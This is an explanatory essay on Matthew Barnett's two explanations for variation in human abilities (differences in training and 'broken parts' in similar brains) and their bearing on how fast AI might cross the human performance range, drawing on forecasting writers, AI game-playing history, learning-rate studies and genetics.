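# Matthew Barnett's two explanations for variation in human abilities, and what they imply for AI takeoff speed

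## The claim that AI would pass quickly through the human range

*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* is a 2019 essay by Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting who later co-developed the framework behind Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. He published it on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Ben Pace had asked on the same forum, in *Why so much variance in human intelligence* (2019), why some people can learn the mathematics needed to build a rocket while others struggle with basic fractions, even though their brains are nearly identical. Barnett's first answer is that people differ more in what they have learned than in how well they learn. His second is that brains of nearly the same design can perform very differently when some part works badly.

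The puzzle bears on how much warning people would have of very capable AI. The *human range* runs from the weakest to the strongest human performance, on one task or in general. The *crossing time* is how long AI takes to go from the bottom of that range to the top. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. According to *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the width of the human range determines how much time passes between AI that matters economically and AI that could threaten human existence. A narrow range would leave developers little time to correct their safety methods by trial and error.

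### Yudkowsky's scales

Barnett starts from a picture in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky writes that in everyday life people imagine intelligence as a line with a "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. His preferred scale begins with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee. The village idiot and Einstein are side by side, well to the right of the chimpanzee, and the line continues far beyond them with no human on it. When Yudkowsky showed this scale at the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be way off on the right. Yudkowsky also describes a scale that some academics seem to use, on which the mouse, the chimpanzee and several grades of human are evenly spaced and even a "transhuman" is below Einstein.

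The preferred scale combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. One is that minds could be far more intelligent than Einstein. Yudkowsky argues that evolution shaped the brain for hunting and for arguing over shares of meat, so physics is an unlikely use for it, and multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) adds that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so thought could in principle run about a million times faster.

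The other claim is that the distance between any two humans is small. Here Yudkowsky measures distance by how much the designs of their brains differ. The village idiot's brain has the same main parts as Einstein's, such as the cerebellum and the hippocampus, and any genetic differences between the two amount to small adjustments to the same design.

A person could accept that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's and still think the human range is wide. Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff in the 2013 paper rests mainly on the idea that an AI could repeatedly use its gains in ability to improve itself, so it does not depend only on the human range being narrow. The 2008 essay is mostly about which ideals a person should aim at, and it contains no estimate of how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

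### From similar brains to a short crossing time

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence about the future of AI, laid out the argument about speed in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) in order to reject it. Step by step, the narrow-range argument runs as follows:

1. Human brains are nearly alike, from the slowest person's to the sharpest person's.
2. So the human range is small within the space of possible designs.
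3. So little engineering effort separates an AI at the bottom of the range from an AI at the top.
4. So the crossing time is short, and AI will be superhuman almost as soon as it is nearly human.

One reply to Pace's question put rough numbers on the similarity. A mouse brain has about 75 million neurons and a human brain about 85 billion, a ratio of roughly 1,130. Human brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 percent. Getting from the mouse to the human takes about 74 successive increases of 10 percent, and getting there from the chimpanzee, whose brain is about a third the size of a human's, takes about 12. Nearly all people fall within three standard deviations of the average, a range of six steps. That range is narrow compared with the distance from the mouse, but not especially narrow compared with the distance from the chimpanzee. Neuron count is also a crude proxy for intelligence,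 since the same reply gives its correlation with IQ among humans as about 0.3.

The later steps have a different weakness. The first premise is about anatomy, the third about engineering effort, and the fourth about calendar time. Two similar designs may not be similarly hard to reach, and the time a given amount of engineering takes depends on how many people do it and how fast their computers improve.

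The best-known image for the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave a TED talk in 2015, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, while he was director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He imagined AI starting from zero and taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot. It would then pass the theoretical physicist Ed Witten a few moments later. "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," Bostrom said; it would more likely swoosh right by. He had already used the same image in the first chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he also traces the great leap in human cognitive ability to relatively minor changes in the size and organization of the brain.

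That second idea is hard to reconcile with the first. In the talk, Bostrom compared Witten with Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 lexical tokens, and argued that the differences between their brains cannot be very complicated, because only 250,000 generations separate them from their last common ancestor. If small differences in design always took little engineering to bridge, AI should also get from the chimpanzee to the village idiot quickly, but Bostrom expected that step to take years of "really, really hard work".

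### How far apart people are

In AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, which was online by 2017, Grace argues that the human range looks large relative to the space below it, judging by performance on tasks people care about. She sets aside how far ability could extend above the human level, so she disagrees with Yudkowsky only about the distance between humans.

On most tasks, she observes, human performance ranges from that of some people in comas, who can do almost nothing, to that of the world champion, and there seem to be people at every level between. Skilled people also differ widely. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone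 scored 100. Programmers may differ tenfold in output, though people dispute that figure. These comparisons include only people skilled enough to be in the field, so the gap between an average person and the best should be larger. Physical abilities vary in a similar way, with the fastest runners covering a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

These figures show that people differ a lot, but they are poor measures of how much. A Putnam score of zero mostly shows that the problems are hard, not that the entrant has no mathematical ability. IQ is no better. As a commenter noted in another reply to Pace, test makers chose 15 points as the standard deviation for convenience, so scoring one standard deviation above average does not mean being 15 percent smarter. Grace herself says it is unclear how much of the large multiples comes from underlying ability and how much from learning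 or non-cognitive skills.

### How long AI took

Her other measure is the difficulty of building a machine that performs at a given level, for which she had historical evidence. Chess players have Elo ratings, based on their game results, that range from about 800 for a beginner to about 2800 for a world champion. Programs took roughly 40 years to improve from 1300 to 2800. In Go, they took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In checkers, about 40 years passed between a 1952 program that could challenge a respectable amateur and Chinook, a 1994 program that played at world-class level.

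For the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Grace had data only on the top of the human range. AI took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating Ken Jennings in 2011. She guessed from other games that the distance from beginner to champion was at least four times as long as that stretch, which gives at least a decade for the whole range.

Scott Alexander found this evidence "overall very convincing" in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post that sets Grace's data against Yudkowsky's argument. Alexander also describes the case that looks best for Yudkowsky, which is Go. Within six months, Go programs went from never having won a professional game to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. They took decades to cross the whole human range but only months to cross the top of it, so how fast the progress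 appears depends largely on the starting point chosen.

In October 2020 AI Impacts published a set of follow-ups with more careful end points:

| Task | From first attempt to beginner level | From beginner level to the top mark | Top mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | Rating above any human's, 2006 |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years | Better than the best player, 2017 |
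| English draughts (checkers) | about 4 years, under 10 | over 33 years, perhaps 38 | Level with the world champion, 1994 |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years | Strong professional, 2018 |
| ImageNet image classification | over 14 years | 3 years | Trained human, 2015 |

The chess figure grew partly because it is now measured from a rating of 800 points instead of 1300. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace dates the start to 1957 from a diagram whose sources she could not find. She puts the end at 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, instead of 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Grace could establish only that programs were already beating beginners by 1987, so the 30-year figure for Go is a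 minimum.

The evidence for the other two games is thinner. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) draws mostly on Wikipedia articles that disagreed with one another. Its end point is a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness made him withdraw. Korzekwa (2020) based the starting date for StarCraft, a real-time strategy video game, on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The measured period ends when the program AlphaStar beat a player who seems to have ranked about 13th on that year's tournament circuit, so crossing the full human range would have taken longer.

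ImageNet, where the task is to name what a photograph shows in up to five guesses, is the exception. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried it without training and got a median of 81 percent right. A program beat that in 2012 with 84.7 percent. In 2015 another got 95.5 percent, slightly better than the 94.9 percent of a person who had studied the categories. Few people practice this task seriously, so nobody knows how well the best possible human would do, and the three years from 2012 to 2015 cover only part of the human range.

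The table partly supports both views. In chess and StarCraft, the first programs played about as well as beginners, and programs then needed decades to reach the top. This supports Grace's view that the human range is large relative to what lies below it, although the count leaves out the work that made a first program possible. With images, programs took more than 14 years to reach an untrained person's level and only three more to reach a trained person's, much as Yudkowsky's scale would suggest. Chess also supports his claim that there is a lot of room above the human range. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, more than 650 points above the level at which programs overtook people.

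Calendar time is still an imperfect measure of difficulty. Yudkowsky remarks that enthusiasts put little effort into chess programs compared with what Intel spent on better chips, and the programs might have crossed the same range sooner with more effort. Grace adds other limits. Her best-documented cases are board games, and she had not looked closely enough at poker or arithmetic to include them. General intelligence might behave differently from these narrow skills, for example because training makes less difference to it. Past crossing times would also be a weaker guide if AI came to improve by a new route, such as redesigning itself. All of these figures end in 2020 and describe systems that each did one kind of task.

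### Barnett's diagnosis

Grace mentions training as a caveat, and Barnett made it central. He writes that her page prompted his essay, which he wrote up separately because none of the answers Pace had received quite matched his own. Barnett agrees with Grace that human abilities vary widely, but he objects that people in the dispute conflate *learning ability* with *competence*. Learning ability is how much skill or knowledge a learner gains from a given amount of instruction or practice, and competence is how well someone performs a task now.

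A chess rating measures competence, and much of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from years of practice. Training also helps explain the gap between human scores on ImageNet, since the person with the higher score had studied the categories and the people with the lower score had not. If Barnett is right, people could be close together in learning ability, roughly as Yudkowsky pictures them, even though programs took decades to cover the human range in competence. Barnett attributes the variation that training doesn't explain to small faults in otherwise similar brains, an idea he takes from Grace's own page. He doesn't say whether any of this makes a fast or a gradual takeoff more likely, only that he is "not so sure" and that the implications are "non-obvious".

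## The first explanation: people differ more in what they have learned than in how well they learn

Barnett takes the distinction between learning ability and competence from Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Barnett quotes a passage from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) in which Drexler observes that people call a child intelligent for the ability to learn and an expert intelligent for competence. A bright child may know very little, and an expert may have stopped learning years ago. Drexler adds that AI developers routinely separate learning from competence.

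Barnett bases his case that people are alike in learning ability on everyday observation. He says that people follow lectures at about the same pace and read at similar speeds, and that those who speed-read or watch videos at double speed retain less. He dismisses stories of someone learning quantum mechanics in a weekend as tall tales, and thinks it is hard to find a better route to expertise than long, focused practice. This evidence is weak, because two students who hear the same lecture at the same pace may learn very different amounts from it.

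Barnett anticipates the objection that a student who takes a graduate mathematics course without the prerequisites will struggle with basic concepts while everyone else learns the material. He replies that success in a course depends on both learning ability and competence at connecting new material to prior knowledge, so the unprepared student may be just as able to learn as the others. That is possible, but a well-prepared student who learns slowly would also get a low grade, so grades alone can't show which factor is responsible.

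Barnett's other example is chess. He expects that Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, could beat him while playing blindfolded and upside down. But he says Carlsen has practiced for several hours a day since the age of five, while he has hardly practiced at all. Among experts with equal practice, he still expects a lot of variation, though much less than between himself and Carlsen. Carlsen's own account fits this argument less well. *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) quotes an interview in which Carlsen recalled learning the moves at five or six but hardly playing before he turned eight. He became a grandmaster at 13, a little over five years later, although a common rule of thumb is that expertise takes ten years.

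### Two claims about learning

Barnett states this explanation as two testable claims. The first is that people with equal background knowledge and motivation will learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. The second is that most people could learn whatever top performers can if they actually tried. By contrast, a mouse couldn't learn chess however hard it tried, and no human could learn chess in 90 dimensions.

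Either claim could be true without the other. If everyone eventually reached the same level but some people took ten times as long as others, only the claim about limits would be true. If people improved at the same pace but stopped at different levels, only the claim about rates would be true.

Barnett quotes Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, on the limits of what people can learn. About 15 percent of people in Western Europe could read four hundred years ago, and Khan suspects that a member of the clergy would have guessed that 20 or 30 percent were capable of it. A commenter replied that nearly everyone today can read by a minimal definition, but that 20 or 30 percent is closer to the truth by a strict one. Barnett says his main argument does not depend on optimism about how much people can learn.

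A made-up example shows how small differences in learning can go with large differences in performance. Suppose that

skill = learning rate × √(hours of practice)

Suppose skill equals a person's learning rate times the square root of the hours they practice. A slower learner with a rate of 1 who practices for 100 hours reaches a skill of 1 × 10 = 10. A faster learner with a rate of 1.3 who practices for 10,000 hours reaches 1.3 × 100 = 130. The faster learner is 13 times as skilled, but would be only 1.3 times as skilled if both had practiced for the same number of hours. The gap is larger when measured in time, because the slower learner needs 1.3², or about 1.7, times as many hours to reach any given level.

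Barnett applies the distinction to machines as well. By his figures, the Go program AlphaGo needed a hundred million games to become as good as Lee Sedol, who had played only about 50,000. The nearest machine counterpart of learning ability is *sample efficiency*, meaning how few examples or attempts a learner needs to reach a given level. AlphaGo's sample efficiency was about 2,000 times worse than Lee's, but it could still match him because a computer can play games much faster than a person can.

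### Barnett's weaker claim

In January 2021, LessWrong users were reviewing the forum's posts from 2019. *Credence polls for 26 claims from the 2019 Review* asked them to assign probabilities to both of Barnett's claims, which were worded almost as he had written them. The polls' creator noticed by January 9 that some people had given low probabilities, and asked Barnett to respond.

Barnett answered that he would now put his view differently. Human learning rates are "still highly unequal", he wrote, but given equal background and motivation, they vary much less than people's performance on tasks they have learned. He thus gave up the claim that learning rates are roughly equal, and other commenters also doubted that they vary less than performance.

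One guessed the opposite, that expert plumbers are all about equally good and a bright plumber differs from a dull one in how quickly they became expert. Barnett replied that plumbing may have a low skill ceiling, whereas in chess or Go the brightest players end up much better than the dullest. Both could be right. In the made-up example, suppose nobody's skill can exceed 100. The faster learner reaches 100 after about 5,900 hours and the slower one after 10,000, and then they perform equally well. So Barnett's weaker claim can hold only for tasks on which people don't all reach the ceiling.

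Another commenter wrote that learning rates differ a lot and are closely tied to general intelligence, the common factor psychologists infer from people's tendency to perform similarly across different mental tests. Barnett agreed that rates differ but thought the important question was whether they vary more or less than performance. A correlation with intelligence can't settle that, because it could be just as strong if everyone's learning rates were close together.

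A commenter raised a different problem, which is that someone who practices deliberately will vastly outperform someone who guesses and checks. If a good study method counts as background knowledge, Barnett's claim is easier to defend but harder to test, because researchers would also have to equalize people's methods. Barnett preferred to compare people in the same learning environment, such as a single lecture. That would equalize the teaching, but listeners could still use different methods to learn from it.

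In an earlier exchange, a commenter objected that some people struggle to learn to read or add. Barnett suggested looking only at college-educated people who have no difficulty focusing on hard intellectual work. Learning ability may well vary less in that group, but the group leaves out much of the human range.

Even with an agreed group of people, the comparison depends on the scale. Learning rates are measured in units such as skill gained per hour, and performance in units such as rating points. Dividing one person's score by another's removes the units, but different scales for the same skill give different ratios. A chess champion rated 2800 has 3.5 times the rating of a beginner rated 800. But every 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies the expected odds by ten, so a gap of 2,000 points means odds of 100,000 to one. Barnett doesn't say which scale he has in mind, and "less unequal"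 has no definite meaning without one.

### Students in online courses

The best-known evidence for similar learning rates comes from Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. They analyzed 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students who used online practice systems in mathematics, science and language courses, from elementary school to college. The records came in 27 datasets. Researchers had divided each course into small skills, and the software gave students feedback on their errors. The statistical model fits a straight line to each student's progress on each skill:

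log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Both the starting level and the learning rate include one adjustment for the student and another for the skill.

After lectures or readings, a typical student started at about 65 percent correct and needed about seven practice attempts to reach 80 percent. The table compares students a quarter of the way up each ranking with students three quarters of the way up:

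| Ranking | Measure | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| By initial knowledge | Starting accuracy | 55.2% | 75.2% |
| By initial knowledge | Attempts needed to reach 80% | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| By learning rate | Gain in accuracy per attempt | 1.70 points | 2.56 points |
| By learning rate | Attempts needed to reach 80% | 7.9 | 6.9 |

Students needed more than nine extra attempts if they started behind, and about one if they learned slowly. Koedinger and colleagues had hoped to find out why some students learn faster, but they concluded that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn.

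They also wrote that anyone with good conditions and enough practice will master advanced calculus, and Koedinger said something similar in Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner*. The data don't support claims that strong, because they cover small skills practiced by students already enrolled in the courses, and 80 percent accuracy is far below what top performers achieve. So the study is relevant to Barnett's claim about learning rates, but hardly at all to his claim about limits.

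Justin Skycak argues in the blog post *Critique of Paper* that the learning rates are less similar than the study's wording suggests. The table partly supports him. The faster learners gained 1.5 times as much accuracy per attempt as the slower ones, while the better-prepared students started with only 1.4 times the accuracy of the less prepared. Students differed slightly more in learning rate than in initial knowledge by those ratios, but they differed far more in initial knowledge when measured by the number of attempts they needed.

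Differences in learning rate also matter more the longer people practice. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles typically differed by 0.83 log-odds in starting level and by 0.018 log-odds per attempt in learning rate. If students kept improving at constant rates, the difference in learning rate would take about 46 attempts to add up to the difference in starting level. That is a lot of practice for a student who needs seven attempts to master a skill, but very little compared with the thousands of hours behind a high chess rating.

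Skycak also objects that the measure leaves out what students learn from instruction before they start practicing. A student who learns a lot from a lecture starts practicing at a higher level, and the model counts this as initial knowledge. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that differences in starting level come from earlier experience, such as talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. Differences in learning ability could also explain some of this variation.

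Others have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, applied the model to more than 15,000 students using mathematics software made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. They judged that the spread in learning rates was again small, although in four of the six topics it was larger than the typical figure in the original study. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* extends the result to chemistry courses at two-year colleges, using data from more than 612,000 student interactions. Students' initial knowledge varied greatly, but their learning rates depended very little on how well they had been prepared in mathematics.

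A more serious problem is that the estimated spread depends on which attempts the model includes. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, reproduced the original results on 26 of the 27 datasets and then changed which attempts they included. Some students had made a handful of attempts at a skill and others hundreds. People usually improve quickly at first and more slowly later, so a line through 300 attempts will be flatter than a line through the first ten, even for the same student.

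Lee and colleagues therefore kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. Across the 20 datasets where this was possible, the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 percent, while the spread in initial knowledge hardly changed. In all nine datasets where they compared short and long runs of practice, learning rates varied more in the short runs. They expect the same problem in the replication by Simpson and colleagues, who used the same model on the same kind of records.

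This doesn't establish that students learn at very different rates. Lee and colleagues consider the question open and regard their own estimates as no closer to the truth than the original ones. But the main evidence for "roughly equal" rates was the small spread, which more than doubles under a reasonable change in method. Barnett's weaker claim holds up better, because even if learning rates were twice as spread out, differences in starting level would still matter more over the first several attempts.

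### Practice and expertise

Studies of expertise cover much longer periods and are less favorable to Barnett. Gobet and Campitelli asked 104 chess players in Argentina, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, how many hours they had practiced in each year of their lives. The 34 players with usable records of reaching master level needed 11,053 hours on average. The fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, almost eight times as many. Counting only solitary study, the slowest needed 22 times as many hours as the fastest. Some players practiced for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

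Under the made-up formula, an eightfold difference in hours corresponds to a 2.8-fold difference in learning rate, which is much smaller but still too large to call "roughly equal". But the comparison uses the two most extreme players out of 34, and they reported their hours from memory. The players also had different backgrounds. Those who took up serious play at a younger age had higher ratings even after Gobet and Campitelli controlled for total practice. Players who had ever had a coach were rated 168 points higher than others with the same amount of group practice. Some of the difference in hours may therefore come from an early start or good teaching, which Barnett's claim assumes to be equal.

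Practice can improve one person's performance a great deal, but this does not show that people differ in skill mainly because they have practiced different amounts. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a college student who could at first repeat seven random digits, a typical number, and could repeat 79 after more than 200 hours of training. Everyone could improve with practice even if the people who practiced most were still the worst performers, which could happen if slow learners put in extra hours to keep up.

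The same three psychologists had earlier combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014). Deliberate practice means structured activity designed to improve performance. In the figures published in 2014, differences in the total amount of deliberate practice accounted for 12 percent of the variation in performance overall. The share was 26 percent in games, 21 percent in music and 18 percent in sports, but only 4 percent in education and less than 1 percent in professions.

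The other 88 percent includes measurement error and differences in teaching as well as differences in learning ability, so these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that competence differs mainly because of training. Studies like these also mostly compare people who have already taken up an activity. The weakest player in the Argentine sample had a rating of 1490, far above a beginner's. Adding people who had never played would widen the range of practice, and practice would then probably explain more of the variation in skill. Practice accounts for the gap between Carlsen and Barnett much better than for the gap between two serious players.

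The published shares of variation explained by practice could also be too high. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist quoted by Macnamara and colleagues, suggested that people stop doing what they don't do well, so those with more ability end up practicing more. The share also depended on how researchers counted hours, at 20 percent in studies that interviewed people about their past but only 5 percent in studies that logged practice as it happened.

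### Learning trials in apes and humans

Another way to test learning ability is to count how many trials learners need for the same new task. In a 2023 forum discussion about the breadth of human ability, a commenter quoted a 1960s psychology paper on the oddity problem, in which the learner must pick the object that differs from the rest. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The commenter concluded that the gap between the best and worst humans was about as large as the gap between the worst humans and monkeys.

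The difference between the children and the best humans is 622 trials, about as wide as the 710-trial gap between the children and the monkeys. The human range looks much wider when measured as a ratio, because the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, while the monkeys needed only 1.9 times as many as the children.

The "worst humans" here are also young children. The commenter did not give the age of the fastest group, but if they were adults, their brains were more mature and they had spent many more years comparing objects. Koedinger and colleagues describe earlier research in which children and adults practiced mentally rotating shapes. The two groups' learning curves matched once the researchers assumed that the adults had already had about 2,000 more chances to practice. An adult's head start can therefore look like faster learning. Testing Barnett's claim on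 the oddity problem would require trial counts from adults with similar backgrounds.

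## The second explanation: similar brains can perform very differently

In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Barnett imagines a reader objecting that some people can't learn calculus or programming however hard they try, even with the prerequisites and motivation. He agrees "to an extent", although he thinks most people probably could learn both. He attributes the remaining cases to small faults in the brain, or "broken parts".

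It is hard to know how many such people there are. A commenter on the essay described an experiment in which beginning programmers fell into two groups, only one of which did well. Another commenter thought the story probably came from a 2006 paper that was retracted in 2014, although in 2009 its author had published a meta-analysis supporting the finding.

### A hundred broken machines

Barnett asks readers to picture 100 identical machines that make widgets at the same pace. He then breaks a different random part in each one. Some machines stop completely, some fail now and then or make fewer widgets, and some carry on as before because the broken part was unimportant. The machines are still nearly identical in design, but their output now ranges from nothing to the full rate.

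Grace had made the same point in 2015 with an analogy to a yard full of rocket cars. The cars look alike, but some can reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. If the slow ones are rocket cars with broken fuel tanks, then building a car at home that matches the slowest doesn't mean it will soon match the fastest. Repairing a broken rocket car might take an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs, whereas getting from the first car that could exceed two miles per hour to a rocket car took about two centuries. In the same way, the smartest people may have better copies of the design that everyone shares.

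The extreme case is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one, but an AI that outperforms a dead person is not therefore close to outperforming a living one. A reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which is the difference that matters most. Grace agreed, and said she meant that similar structure on the surface doesn't guarantee similar performance. She argued that quick and slow brains must also differ in important ways that their structure doesn't reveal.

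Barnett also quotes AI Impacts, which argues that breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random piece rarely makes it better. Many parts have to fit together for a machine to work, and most random changes spoil the fit. The existence of people who perform badly is therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to improve on those who perform well.

### Why harmful mutations persist

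Grace attributes the faults to harmful genetic mutations, which arise in every generation and take time for natural selection to remove. The harmful mutations a person carries are their *mutational load*. J.B.S. Haldane worked out the theory about a century ago. As *Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects* explains, harmful variants reach an equilibrium when mutation adds them as fast as selection removes them.

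A made-up example shows why this leads to variation. Suppose each person is born with one new harmful mutation on average, and each harmful mutation reduces the number of children its carrier has by 1 percent. Selection then removes about 1 percent of the existing mutations in each generation. If *n* is the average number of harmful mutations per person, the equilibrium is

*n* = 0.99*n* + 1, so *n* = 100

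If people inherit each of these mutations independently, the standard deviation is about √100, or 10, so most people carry between 80 and 120. If the mutations affect the brain, people will differ in ability.

This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain. AI Impacts concludes that people should expect variation in ability whether brains are easy or hard to improve, so the variation can't show which is true. Grace allows for one exception, if the harm done by a typical mutation is closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly more intelligent human.

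### Does the explanation concede a wide range?

Barnett also predicts that people with no harmful mutations or cognitive deficits would have "extremely similar" learning ability. He adds that there aren't really any such people, which is why even those near the top differ. Researchers therefore can't test the prediction directly, and could at most check whether people with fewer harmful mutations and deficits differ less from one another.

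The commenter who had pointed out that some people struggle with reading or addition didn't think it helped to call the causes "broken parts." Those who struggle are still people, the commenter wrote, so human learning ability has a wide range. Barnett replied that the phrase was not a moral judgment and that he has similar difficulties himself. He added that his main point was about training.

This reply doesn't answer the objection. If the human range includes everyone, faults widen it, whatever their cause. Barnett can still say that human brains are similar in design, but not that people are similar in learning ability. He accepted this in 2021, when he wrote that learning rates are highly unequal. Training, his first explanation, therefore accounts for only part of the variation in competence, and differences in learning ability account for some of the rest.

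Barnett also uses "broken part" very broadly, to cover things such as procrastinating on Reddit and losing concentration during a boring lecture. But his claim about learning rates compares people with equal motivation, which should already rule out much of the effect of procrastination and boredom. Both could also come from a person's surroundings rather than a fault in the brain.

If every obstacle to learning counts as a broken part, every slow learner has one by definition, and no evidence could count against the explanation. To test it, researchers would have to identify a fault before looking at how well the person learns. The same commenter doubted that anyone could do this yet, since nobody knows how people's brains differ or has a useful definition of "the same" hardware. Genetics partly solves this problem, because researchers can find a damaged gene without knowing anything about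 its carrier's abilities.

### The gap between mouse and human

Two years before Barnett's essay, Alexander considered mutational load in his Slate Star Codex post and thought it left too much unexplained. He wrote that mutations may well cause people to differ, but that the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein. If so, it is puzzling that computers took decades to cross the human range.

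Alexander tried two other theories before returning to mutations. One was that the brain evolved for tasks such as moving through trees, and can play chess only by imitating a general-purpose computer very inefficiently. He compares this to a child whose powerful gaming computer runs only Minecraft, so the child has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Good chess players might be people who can use more of the brain's real power for chess. But driving uses abilities the brain evolved for, such as recognizing objects and coordinating movement, and in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

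The other theory was that computers are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall performance is within the human range. Alexander thought this was true but still found it surprising that the average would fall in that range so often.

His last theory combines mutational load with the idea that humans are far above every other animal. He illustrates it with an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Mutations can then leave someone far below Einstein but still well above a chimpanzee. The human range takes up 150 of the 200 points. An AI that improved at a constant rate and took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's, including 37.5 years within the human range.

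The numbers are invented, and Alexander's real measurements are inconclusive. Encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Chimpanzees are closer to humans by ratio, but closer to mice by subtraction. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume varied by 450 cubic centimeters, from 1,050 to 1,500, and the smallest brain was at least 550 cubic centimeters larger than a chimpanzee's. Alexander suspects that brain size understates the variation in intelligence, because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

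This theory answers his own objection to mutational load. Faults can reduce performance from its maximum to zero, so the higher the maximum, the more they can reduce it. Alexander also cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence. That is a huge extrapolation, but if it is even roughly right, people without faults would be far more intelligent than Einstein. This would contradict Barnett's description of the brightest people as those who can use the full capacity of their brains.

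Barnett finds Alexander's last theory plausible in some domains but not compelling overall. He gives little reason beyond saying that the distinction between learning and competence changes the comparison. He agrees that humans are "lightyears above many animals" in learning, but on that view people could still be fairly close to one another.

### Evidence from genetics

Some genetic variants are close to literal broken parts. A protein-truncating variant, for example, cuts short a gene's instructions for making a protein. An early study, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no link between cognitive ability and the number of rare protein-altering variants a person carries, but it included only 1,596 people.

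Much larger studies did find a link. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the protein-coding DNA of 454,787 people in UK Biobank, a long-running health study. People with a greater number of rare protein-truncating variants had less education, slower reactions and lower scores on a reasoning test. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) studied 76,783 people without schizophrenia and found lower general cognitive ability among carriers of damaging variants.

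Damage to a single gene, such as *KDM5B*, can impair cognition. About one UK Biobank participant in 1,900 has a damaged copy of *KDM5B*, and Chen and colleagues found that these people had 1.5 fewer years of schooling on average. A typical common variant linked to education changes schooling by only 1.4 weeks. Damage to both copies of *KDM5B* causes intellectual disability, while people with one damaged copy often score within the normal range. Mice with one disabled copy also did worse on memory tests than normal mice, and mice with two did worse still.

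Such variants strongly affect the people who carry them but explain little of the variation in the whole population. Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, searched for rare and common variants that affect scores on the UK Biobank reasoning test. They estimated the scores of people who had not taken the test from other information about them. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, estimate how much of the variation among adults each kind explains.

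| | Rare damaging variants in genes | Common variants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number identified | 26 genes | 550 variants | van den Berg and colleagues |
| Typical effect on a carrier's score | 0.25 to 1 standard deviation | Under 0.1 standard deviation | van den Berg and colleagues |
| Share of variation among adults | About 1% | About 20% | Malawsky and colleagues |

Damage to any of the 26 genes lowered scores, as expected if breaking something is easier than improving it. But only about one person in 200 carries a damaging variant in any of these genes, so such variants can't be the main reason most people's scores differ.

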